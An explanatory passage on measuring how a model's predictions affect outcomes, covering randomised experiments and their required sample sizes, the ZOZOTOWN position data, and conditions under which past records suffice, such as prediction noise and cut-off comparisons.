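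The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. They also kept the changes small enough to avoid annoying participants, so the result is a lower bound on the effect a search engine could have.

### How many people an experiment needs

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses randomisation to test whether predictions affect outcomes. A developer randomly assigns each person one of two predictions, acts on it, and compares the two groups' outcomes. Comparing people a model rated high-risk with people it rated low-risk wouldn't work, because those groups would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

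If the outcome occurs in a share a of one group and a share b of the other, the estimated minimum size of each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.84 is the threshold for a test with a 5% rate of false alarms. In the earlier example of the bank, 10% of applicants default at the ordinary interest rate and 16% at the high one, which gives about 240 people per group. At that size the test would detect the difference only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many people. If the high rate raised defaults only to 11%, N would be about 7,200.

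Some effects are too small to detect with any experiment of practical size. Gower-Winter and Krempl analysed records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position had a tiny effect on clicks in the men's data, and their test detected it only 52% of the time with samples of 100,000. The test compares averages, so it would also miss a prediction that helped half the people and harmed the other half equally.

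Randomisation is much easier inside a self-improvement loop than in a bank or hospital. It may only mean choosing at random which saved version of the model generates the next batch of training data, whereas a bank can't easily assign interest rates at random and a hospital can't assign life-saving treatment that way.

### When past records are enough

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that records from normal use usually can't replace experiments for measuring how predictions affect outcomes, because most models always make the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a person's feature is x, the model's prediction ŷ equals x, and the outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ. The records show an outcome of 2.5x, but they would look the same if the prediction had no effect and the feature alone produced 2.5x.

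Randomness in the predictions solves this problem because people with the same features then receive different predictions. In simulations based on American census data, a little noise was enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also prove that records can suffice without randomness in two other situations, if the effects of the features and of the prediction are additive.

One is a model more complex than the process it predicts. If the model in the example predicts ŷ = x + x², the outcome becomes 2.5x + 0.5x². If the feature's own effect is known to be linear, the x² term can only have come from the prediction, so its coefficient, 0.5, is the prediction's effect. If the feature's own effect is also curved, this estimate is wrong.

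A model's effect on outcomes can also be measured when its predictions fall into categories. If a bank charges a higher interest rate to everyone with a risk score of 60 or more, applicants at 59.9 and 60.1 are nearly identical apart from the rate, so a jump in defaults at 60 is an effect of the rate. This comparison is most reliable close to the cut-off.

These methods work only if the developer recorded the predictions as well as the features and outcomes. Even then, a developer who ignores the conditions can do worse than one who ignores feedback. In the simulation where the features fully determined the predictions, a model that used past predictions as an input was less accurate at forecasting the results of a new deployment than a model that left them out.

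The proofs cover only effects on outcomes. They exclude cases where people change their features to get a better score, as in strategic classification, and cases where a prediction about one person affects someone else. Randomised records are also limited to predictions that the old model had some chance of making. If an update lets an agent do something entirely new, the developer will have no past examples of how people respond and will have to test the agent in use.
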